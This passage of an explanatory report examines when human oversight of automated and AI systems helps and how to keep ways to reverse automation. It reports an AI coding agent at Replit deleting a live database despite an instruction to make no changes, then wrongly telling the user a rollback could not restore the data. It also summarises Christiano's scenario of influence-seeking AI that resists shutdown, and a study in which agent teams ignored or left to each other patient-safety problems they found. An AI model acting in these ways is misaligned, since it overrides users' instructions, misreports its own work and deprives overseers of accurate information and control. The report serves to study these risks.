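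All of that value depends on the warning. Without one, the company's only use for the manual route is to go back at the end of the first year whatever happens, for a total gain of 10 − 5 = 5. That is less than the 6 it expects from carrying on, so the manual route is worth nothing. With an imperfect warning, the company will miss some bad years and abandon automation in some good ones. A false alarm costs 15, because the company gives up a saving of 10 and pays 5 to go back. If *d* is the share of bad years that it detects and *f* is the share of good years in which it raises a false alarm, the manual route is worth

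(0.2 × 55 × *d*) − (0.8 × 15 × *f*) = 11*d* − 12*f*.

A company that detects three-quarters of bad years and has false alarms in a quarter of good ones gets 5.25, less than half the full value. If it detects only half of bad years and has the same rate of false alarms, it gets 2.5. A fallback is therefore of little use to an organisation that doesn't notice when it needs one, and oversight also helps less when there is no fallback.

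The calculation also suggests why companies remove fallbacks that the public would prefer them to keep. If customers suffer half of the loss of 60, a perfect warning makes the manual route worth 0.2 × (30 − 5) = 5 to the company. The company will then refuse to pay 8 a year earlier to keep the route, even though it is worth 11 to everyone together. A real company would also have to guess the probabilities, and most would face a much lower chance of disaster in the second year than 20%. At 1%, the manual route would be worth 0.55 to everyone together, and dropping it could be the right decision.

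### Companies that went back

Some organisations have reversed automation fairly easily. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality and that the company was recruiting people again, so that customers could always speak to a person.

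Klarna added people for cases that needed them but kept its AI assistant for most of the routine work, although headlines described the change as a retreat from AI. By late 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can restore access to human agents, but weak evidence that it will give up automation.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, arguing that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that its assessment had been inadequate and let the affected staff keep their jobs.

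Both companies had favourable conditions for reversing course. Customer service workers are relatively easy to recruit, and Commonwealth Bank changed its mind while its experienced staff were still available. A union also had a reason to check the bank's figures and a tribunal to which it could take the dispute. A company that discovered the same mistake five years later, after closing its call centre, would find it much harder to go back. Both cases also made the news, while companies that found they could not go back would probably not announce it.

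A software incident in July 2025 also ended better than first seemed likely. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was testing an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. When he questioned the agent, it told him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

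Replit had stored recoverable copies outside the database that the agent deleted, so the deletion could be reversed even though the agent said it couldn't. A less persistent user might have believed the agent and started over. An agent's account of its own mistake may be wrong, like any of its other output, and in this case a person could check it in minutes by pressing a button. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones. Rollback would have been less useful if the agent had emailed all the executives, because it can't recall sent messages.

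### Could a whole society lose the way back?

Airports, banks and grid companies recover with help from outside. Some researchers worry that automation could spread until no such help remained. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described one version, which he calls a correlated automation failure, in the essay *What failure looks like* (2019). In his scenario, society gradually hands important work to AI systems that behave well in normal conditions. Then a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, pushes a few of them into unfamiliar conditions, where they fail. Their failures cause other systems to fail, and people no longer have the means to recover.

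Christiano's main concern, more than ordinary bugs, is that training may produce systems that seek influence and cooperate only while cooperation serves them. These systems might stop cooperating during a crisis and would then resist being switched off. But the argument about recovery also applies to merely unreliable systems, and it rests on several premises that can be checked separately.

Society does not yet depend on automation in most essential work. Most telecom operators, for example, still run well below full autonomy. But how widely automation is used may be the wrong measure, because a small number of systems in critical places could be enough to create dependence. CrowdStrike's failure caused worldwide disruption through less than 1% of Windows machines.

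Automated systems could plausibly fail together because many share suppliers. Thousands of companies already build on models from a few developers, and Kelly and colleagues found that models from different developers can also share a weakness. However, real failures have usually left some systems working. The CrowdStrike file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, and Berlin's kiosks kept working when the check-in desks did not. Whether systems fail together depends partly on what organisations buy, so organisations could reduce the risk if they were willing to pay for variety.

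Past failures count against the premise that people cannot recover, because they recovered from all of the outages described here, mostly within hours or days. Ukraine is the most relevant case. The attackers there deliberately sabotaged the recovery but still failed to stop crews who had trucks and manual switches that could not be reached over a network. But the crews also had fuel, roads and working radios or phones, and Facebook's engineers could travel to the data centres because other services were still working. A failure across many sectors at once would remove some of that help, and no modern country has tested how well it would cope.

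*Warnings do not lead to enough correction.* Organisations do learn from failures, as CrowdStrike and Microsoft did, but they tend to fix the particular fault and remain just as dependent on the system. Christiano adds that a society which handles small failures well may never have a medium-sized one that would persuade it to pay for a larger change. That is possible, but the argument is hard to test because a good record of handling failures and a bad one both seem to support it.

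The economist Robin Hanson criticised Christiano's essay soon after it appeared. He argued that economists' long-running research on hiring agents who know more than their employers gives no reason to expect losses to become catastrophic just because the agent is smarter. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this research in 2020 and found that it gives limited support to either side. Its models usually assume that the employer understands the situation well enough to write a sensible contract and that a court will enforce it. In Christiano's scenario, people lose both that understanding and the ability to enforce contracts.

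*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control slowly, even without a sudden failure or an AI system that seeks power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over most of those roles, the paper argues, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step could be sensible on its own, such as a ministry replacing slow officials with better software, but together the steps could leave people with too little influence to reverse the result.

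The first premise is that institutions treat people well because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' taxes less and are often less democratic. The evidence is disputed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth is associated with less democracy, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and did not find that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Most rich countries also pay pensions to people who no longer work, though pensioners vote and have working relatives.

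The argument also assumes that AI will replace people in nearly all the roles that give them influence. If people kept even a few essential jobs, they could still strike, as a small number of air traffic controllers or dock workers can today. The argument therefore holds only if AI does most of the work and could take over the rest at short notice.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether votes, property and law would make up for people's loss of economic influence. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that people would lose control this way if developers could make each AI system do what its owner wants. People could ask their AI advisers whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. Shareholders would still own companies, and voters could still remove a government.

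Kulveit and colleagues reply that good advice does not solve a problem of competition. A company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down may fall behind its rivals, even if everyone can see where this leads. In a later essay, Kulveit compares some objections to a shell game because they keep moving the difficult part of the problem elsewhere. They rely on government to fix the economy and on voters to fix government, but voters' information and income may by then depend on the same AI systems.

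The reply shows that aligned AI would not automatically be enough, but it does not show that coordination would fail. Governments have restricted profitable technologies before, and voters who saw the problem early would still have the power to act. Timing therefore matters a great deal, as it did for the company that needed a warning before its bad year. The Horizon case gives some support to both sides. Subpostmasters with little money or influence eventually won against a state-owned company and its software, but this took twenty years and required judges, journalists and members of Parliament who did not rely on Horizon for the facts.

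## When is less human oversight safer, and can machines do the checking?

People eventually corrected Horizon's errors, but people also cause failures, and a person who steps in can make a working system worse.

Suppose software decides 90% of cases correctly and a reviewer can change any decision. Out of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 wrong decisions but also overturns 45 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. In general, the reviewer improves accuracy only if

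share of errors corrected × error rate > share of right decisions overturned × (1 − error rate).

If software gets 10% of decisions wrong, a reviewer who corrects 30% of those errors can overturn up to 3.3% of the right decisions before adding more errors than they fix. If better software cuts the error rate to 1%, that limit drops to 0.3%. A reviewer who was useful with the old software can therefore be harmful with the new one without getting any worse at the job. This is probably the best argument for removing people from a good system, but it counts every error equally, and a reviewer who overturns 45 harmless decisions to prevent one death may still be worth having.

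### Human error in data centres

Supporters of automation often point out how many failures people cause. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) presents survey results from the Uptime Institute, which studies and certifies data centres. Of 220 respondents, 92% said that human error had contributed to their organisation's serious outages in the past three years. They split almost evenly between calling it a minor, a moderate and a major contributor. The most common problem was staff not following procedures, named by 59%, while 36% blamed the procedures themselves.

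The 92% is a share of respondents, not of outages. Donnellan and colleagues treat human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause, because the two are hard to separate. For example, when an update goes wrong, the cause may be a software defect, a mistaken change or a failed test.

The survey also counts only outages that happened, not the ones people prevented, for example by replacing a failing battery in time. The figure therefore can't show whether a data centre with fewer people would have fewer outages. Many of the errors came from installation and maintenance, which someone still has to do after software takes over the monitoring.

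When Uptime asked operators which investments had most improved reliability, 36% named automation and controls, 47% named training and staffing, and 47% named better procedures. A larger share, 42%, planned to increase spending on automation in 2026. Donnellan and colleagues expect automation to help networks recover faster but also to raise the risk of configuration errors and cascading failures.

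### Driving with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can count crashes per mile for both people and machines. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel. It compares the cars' crash rates with human rates estimated from police reports and state mileage data. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

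Waymo's later figures support the same conclusion. According to EVwire, the company counted 45 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than it would expect from human drivers over 220 million miles to March 2026, a 94% reduction. Those numbers imply about 48 expected crashes and three actual ones, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

Deaths are too rare to compare with the same confidence. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so human drivers would average less than one death over the study's 56.7 million miles. Waymo had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026, but even over that distance, human drivers would average only three or four deaths at the national rate. City streets also differ from the national average.

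The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That comparison is fair if a robotaxi replaces a typical car journey, but a careful professional driver would be harder to beat. The study did not test whether a person watching from the driver's seat would have made Waymo's cars safer or less safe. It provides good evidence that one well-developed system can drive safely without a human driver, but little evidence about less developed systems, such as the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

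### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, a small but statistically significant difference. They did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. So people usually did better with an AI's help, but when the AI was better alone, adding a person often did not improve the result.

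The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Two of the tasks illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

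Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds can reject a bad suggestion about one, while someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the software and overturns too many right answers.

Pairs also did relatively better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, than when they had to choose between options. But only about a tenth of the results involved creative tasks, and the average gain on those could have been due to chance.

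The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so the AI systems in them are old. In most of them, a person and an AI judged the same ordinary cases, whereas a supervisor in a control room mainly needs to catch rare failures. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy could still prevent the worst outcome. The meta-analysis is therefore a good reason not to add a reviewer by default, but it doesn't settle whether to keep an emergency stop.

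### The Überlingen collision, 1 July 2002

A person's intervention can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. The units on the two aircraft exchange signals so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the final minute before the collision in its 2004 report.

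| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 seconds | A controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev keeps descending |
| 8 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
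| 0 seconds | The aircraft collide, and all 71 people on board die |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. The controller's instruction would probably also have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level.

The controller could not see what TCAS had told the crews. He was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested. Technicians doing maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert on his display and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and tried to call Zurich but could not get through.

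The BFU blamed the late instruction, the crew's decision to follow it, and the rules on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew obeyed a controller instead of TCAS. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it.

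That change gave TCAS priority only in the last half-minute or so, when there is no time to compare two instructions. TCAS also has better information at that point, because it exchanges data directly with the other aircraft. Controllers kept authority over everything earlier, including the spacing meant to prevent TCAS warnings. Pilots may still depart from a TCAS instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft.

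### What a good average can hide

A system with a better record may still be more dangerous if it can cause rare but very large losses. Suppose a manual process causes losses of 100 every year. An automated one causes losses of 50 a year, but with a 1% chance each year of an additional loss of 10,000. Its expected loss is 150 a year, 50% more than that of the manual process. But there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without the large loss, and the automated process will then look twice as safe.

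Large losses are more likely when every copy of a system has the same flaw. A faulty software update could introduce the same flaw into 3,000 cars overnight, whereas one human driver's bad habit would not spread that way. Waymo's crash record also covers only the software versions that were on the road at the time, so it is weaker evidence about the next version. Crash counts also leave out other harms, such as Waymo's cars blocking streets during San Francisco's power cut.

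An automated system's record depends partly on people. Waymo's cars had nobody at the wheel, but remote staff responded to the cars' requests for guidance, and other people maintained the cars and retrieved those that got stuck. A manager who dismissed these people because the record was good would remove part of what produced it. The fair comparison is between a whole organisation with human drivers and a whole organisation with driverless cars and their support staff.

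### Why a second checker may add little

If human reviewers are slow or unreliable, an organisation could have a second machine check the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of errors (10% of 10%) get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 10% get through, because the second checker catches nothing that the first one missed.

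Most real pairs are somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share *m* of errors and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

share that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation | Share of errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of errors that get through.

Two checkers built separately can still tend to fail on the same cases. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a version of the same program, then ran a million tests on every version. Several versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some cases are harder than others, and people working separately tend to go wrong on them in similar ways.

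Language models can also make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one large set of tests. Similar training data is a likely reason, so buying the second checker from another company may only partly solve the problem.

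Giving the second checker a different task or different information can help more. In Shin's radiology experiment, a model whose only job was to look for missing findings caught every omission in another model's reports. A mediocre human checker can also be more useful than a good second model. In a hypothetical example, two models that each miss 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, would together miss 5.5%. One of those models and a person who misses 40% of errors, independently of the model, would together miss only 4%. This example leaves out false alarms, which would make the person less useful.

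### AI agents that leave safety to each other

Adding agents can even reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which one manager and eight programmers all ran on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The instructions required the software to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No solution could do both, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and saving money. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even software that treated only 27 of them and discharged everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

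Teams generally caught fewer cases than single agents:

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

The most capable model had the largest gap on this task but the smallest gap, 3 points, when the task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation. Testing one agent, or a team on one task, may therefore be a poor way to predict how a team will behave on another task.

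Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group may fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software and discover that it missed sick patients. When they did find a problem outside their own part of the job, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. A single agent's advantage in the sepsis task averaged 24 points across the models, but shrank to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The same explanation fitted the news task less well.

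Several obvious remedies did not reliably work:

- having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems
- telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system
- giving the team a group chat, although this helped somewhat with two of the models on the sepsis task

Results were best when the manager both wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and appointed one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, the combination raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the document alone. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work, though it did not make them test more.

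This resembles what happened at Knight Capital, where nobody had the job of reading the warning emails. It also fits Skitka's finding that a second crew member did not reduce errors. But all five models came from Anthropic, and the tasks forced a conflict that many real jobs don't have. In addition, the target was only to match a single agent, which may itself make poor choices.

### Can AI judge work that has no clear answer?

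Agents in the sepsis task could count missed cases, but much oversight concerns work with no such measure, such as deciding whether a research plan is worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. They treated experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers, and kept only pairs where the scores clearly differed and the researchers were very confident.

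The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error was about 10 points, so the model may have been only slightly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time.

Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

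Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. By subtraction, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models overweight how closely each one fits that question. If so, a second model with the same bias would be a poor check on the first.

Agreement with humans is also an imperfect standard for judging the models. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering, and a model that disagreed with them could occasionally be right. Still, an organisation that replaced its expert reviewers with these models would get quite different decisions, with no simple way to tell whether they were better.

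### Proving a property once

A mathematical proof can rule out violations of some properties, so no one needs to watch for them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks.

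Programmers had already been testing these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. But even an input of 100 bytes has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. The proofs establish that 239 of the test programs used for fuzzing will not crash, misuse memory or fail a built-in check on any input under 64 megabytes. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made this false.

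Claude wrote the proofs, and a separate program, the kernel of the proof checker Rocq, verified them. The kernel applies fixed logical rules to each step and rejects any proof with a gap, however convincing the argument sounds. Any mistakes in the kernel should have little connection with Claude's. A second language model could not be that independent of Claude. People don't need to trust Claude or read the whole proof, but they do need to check what statement it proves.

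A proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. A program that unpacks compressed files could be proven never to crash and still return the wrong contents every time. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but Australia's Robodebt welfare system illustrates their point. A proof could have confirmed that its software averaged incomes as designed, without showing that averaging was a valid way to calculate debts.

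The proof also depends on a model of the computer. Claude's proofs assume a simplified Linux system, one thread of execution and a RISC-V processor, while most servers and PCs use x86 processors. A week later, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, so this limitation may shrink.

Software outside the proof can still fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in the proof language Lean. Another agent ran more than 105 million fuzzing tests and found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on. It also crashed lean-zip with a 156-byte file whose header gave the size of its contents as several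 exabytes. The code that reads those headers had no proofs.

The Ethereum Foundation also reports that researchers found previously unknown gaps in the formal verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. These gaps were not among the limitations its developers had already listed.

A proof can remove the need to monitor for one type of failure, as long as the code and the assumptions stay the same. If a programmer changes the code, someone has to redo the proof. And nobody can prove that a sepsis classifier will catch 95% of next year's cases, because that depends on who falls ill and how accurately nurses record their symptoms.

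## Which designs and legal duties keep the gaps small?

Nobody can prove in advance that software in a hospital or benefits office will handle every case correctly. But designers can make exceptions more likely to reach a person, limit how far mistakes spread, help staff notice them and preserve a way to undo them. These measures cost money, and an organisation that bears only part of the harm has a reason to spend too little on them, which is one argument for making some oversight a legal duty.

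### Referring uncertain cases to people

An automated system can decide the cases it handles well and pass the rest to people. A learned model usually does this by estimating how likely its answer is to be wrong. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best cut-off in 1970. If reviewers always get the answer right, the software should refer a case when

probability of error × cost of an error > cost of a review.

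Suppose a review costs $8 and a wrong decision costs $400. The software should then refer every case with more than a 2% chance of error. If reviewers correct only half of the errors they see, a review is worth half as much, and the cut-off rises to 4%.

Rule-based software can refer cases to a person too. The EDPS recommends that a welfare system do this when, for example, someone's income records conflict with what they declared. Robodebt's software looked for such conflicts, but by default it raised a debt when it found one.

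Referral fails when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and a lower cut-off does not help when that confidence is close to certainty. The EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health's symptom checker, used by patients of Britain's National Health Service, which failed to detect some serious conditions, including heart attacks.

Referral also requires enough staff to review the cases. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a day and refers 2% of them. At ten minutes each, the 2,000 referred cases take about 333 hours, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. If a crisis raises referrals to 20%, the agency needs about 417 people.

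A staff of 42 can review 2,016 cases a day, so during the crisis the backlog grows by almost 18,000 cases a day and reaches about 90,000 after five days. When referrals return to normal, the staff have time for just 16 extra cases a day, and clearing the backlog would take more than 15 years. With 50 people it would take about seven months. A few spare staff therefore do little to limit the backlog during the crisis but greatly shorten the time needed to clear it.

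A manager could also clear the backlog by cutting each review from ten minutes to one. The same 42 people could then get through all 20,000 cases a day, and the records would still show that a person had reviewed every one. To avoid this, the agency has to decide beforehand which cases can safely wait, who it can call in to help, and what the software should do with a case that nobody has time to read.

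### Staged releases and automatic pauses

A developer can release a change to 1% of machines and check the results before releasing it to the rest, as CrowdStrike now does. This quickly reveals a fault that crashes every machine, but it may miss a rare one. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, a first stage of 10,000 machines has about a 63% chance of including an affected machine. A larger or longer first stage would reveal more faults, but it would also delay the change for everyone else, which is dangerous if the change fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

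Staging works only if the early machines use the change. Knight Capital installed its new code over several days, but the code was not used until the market opened on 1 August, so the gradual installation could not reveal the problem on the eighth server.

Automatic pauses limit damage while a system is running. A well-known example is from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written by staff of the CFTC, a futures regulator, and the SEC, gives the official findings.

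At 2:32 pm, a fund manager's program began selling E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software trades in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then sold them and traded contracts back and forth among themselves. This trading raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster.

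At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, as it does when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the safeguard interrupted the feedback loop without stopping the program that helped start it.

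Nobody could have diagnosed the crash in five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, argues that the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without it. Still, the timing is consistent with the company's account, and a pause that needs no diagnosis is valuable when a fault spreads faster than people can diagnose it.

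The pause covered only one market. Buyers also withdrew from individual shares, some of which sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. The SEC and the exchanges responded with a trial rule that stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes.

A badly designed trading pause can make a crash worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices fell far enough to close the market on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. The two limits were close together, which probably contributed to the falls by making investors hurry to sell before the market closed.

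### Planted errors and random audits

Airport X-ray screeners rarely see a real weapon. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable times and the screener learns immediately whether they caught the planted weapon. Screeners then see weapons more often, which should help them notice real ones. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped volunteers find rare targets afterwards.

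Planted errors also let an agency estimate the share of errors that its reviewers catch. It can't calculate this from ordinary records because nobody knows how many real errors got through. The agency with 2,000 referrals a day could plant 20 errors a day, which would add 1% to its reviewers' work and produce 100 results in five days. If reviewers caught 80 of them, the true share would probably be between 71% and 87%.

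An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The recommendations may usually have been right, or officers may not have been checking them. Planting wrong recommendations in practice cases could help show which, without putting a real victim at risk.

Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and staff must remove every planted case before it leads to a payment or an arrest. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases, which can contain only the kinds of error someone has thought of. Reviewers will therefore probably catch a larger share of planted errors than of real ones.

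Planted errors test the reviewers, but most cases never reach a reviewer. To check those, an organisation can audit a random sample of the decisions that software made alone. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one error needs a sample of roughly 3 divided by the error rate:

| Error rate | Cases to audit | Staff time at ten minutes each |
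|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4,993 hours |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who recognises only 60% of them needs about 500 cases, not 299, to find an error when the error rate is 1%. Estimating that rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 cases, even for an auditor who recognises every error.

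Random samples are also inefficient at finding problems in small groups. Suppose people with only one name make up 1% of applicants, and a system decides 10% of their cases wrongly but makes no other errors. The overall error rate is 0.1%, so a random audit needs almost 3,000 cases. An auditor who sampled only people with one name would need 29. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. But an organisation still needs some purely random checks to find problems in groups that nobody suspected.

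### Rehearsing the way back

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its live database. The company then discovered that its regular backups had been failing and that nobody had received the warning emails. It recovered most of the data only because an engineer had happened to make a copy about six hours earlier.

A routine rehearsal would have exposed this. In a rehearsal, staff restore a backup to a spare machine, check that the data are complete and time the work. Netflix went further with a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. The shutdowns occasionally cause small disruptions that customers may notice.

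Minimum practice rules maintain the skills of individual pilots and reactor operators, while drills without the automation show whether the organisation has enough staff, working telephones and usable paper forms.

A full drill can postpone more appointments than it saves. Suppose a clinic sees 200 patients a day with its software. Without the software, it sees 120 if the staff have practised and 60 if they haven't. Each one-day drill therefore postpones 80 appointments. If the clinic expects one five-day outage every ten years, preparation saves 300 appointments over that time, but yearly drills postpone 800. A drill every five years postpones only 160 and still saves the 300 if the staff remember enough between drills. This calculation counts all appointments equally, although a clinic can choose which patients to postpone for a drill but not for an outage. Practising in one department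 at a time would also reduce the disruption, but it might miss shortages that appear only when every department needs the same staff.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has the most detailed legal duties of this kind. They apply to "high-risk" systems. One group, listed in the act's Annex III, includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Another is AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

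Article 14 concerns providers, the organisations that develop these systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires them to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
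- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

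According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them.

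The articles address three of the four conditions that the EDPS took from Sterz and colleagues. Providers must supply information and the means to intervene, and deployers must give overseers authority. Neither article directly addresses the fourth condition, the overseer's intentions. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time for a review. An agency that gave its reviewers one minute per case might be failing to provide "necessary support", but a regulator would have to make that argument. Six months of logs would also help little in a dispute like Robodebt, where people had to explain earnings from five years before.

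As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them the month before:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

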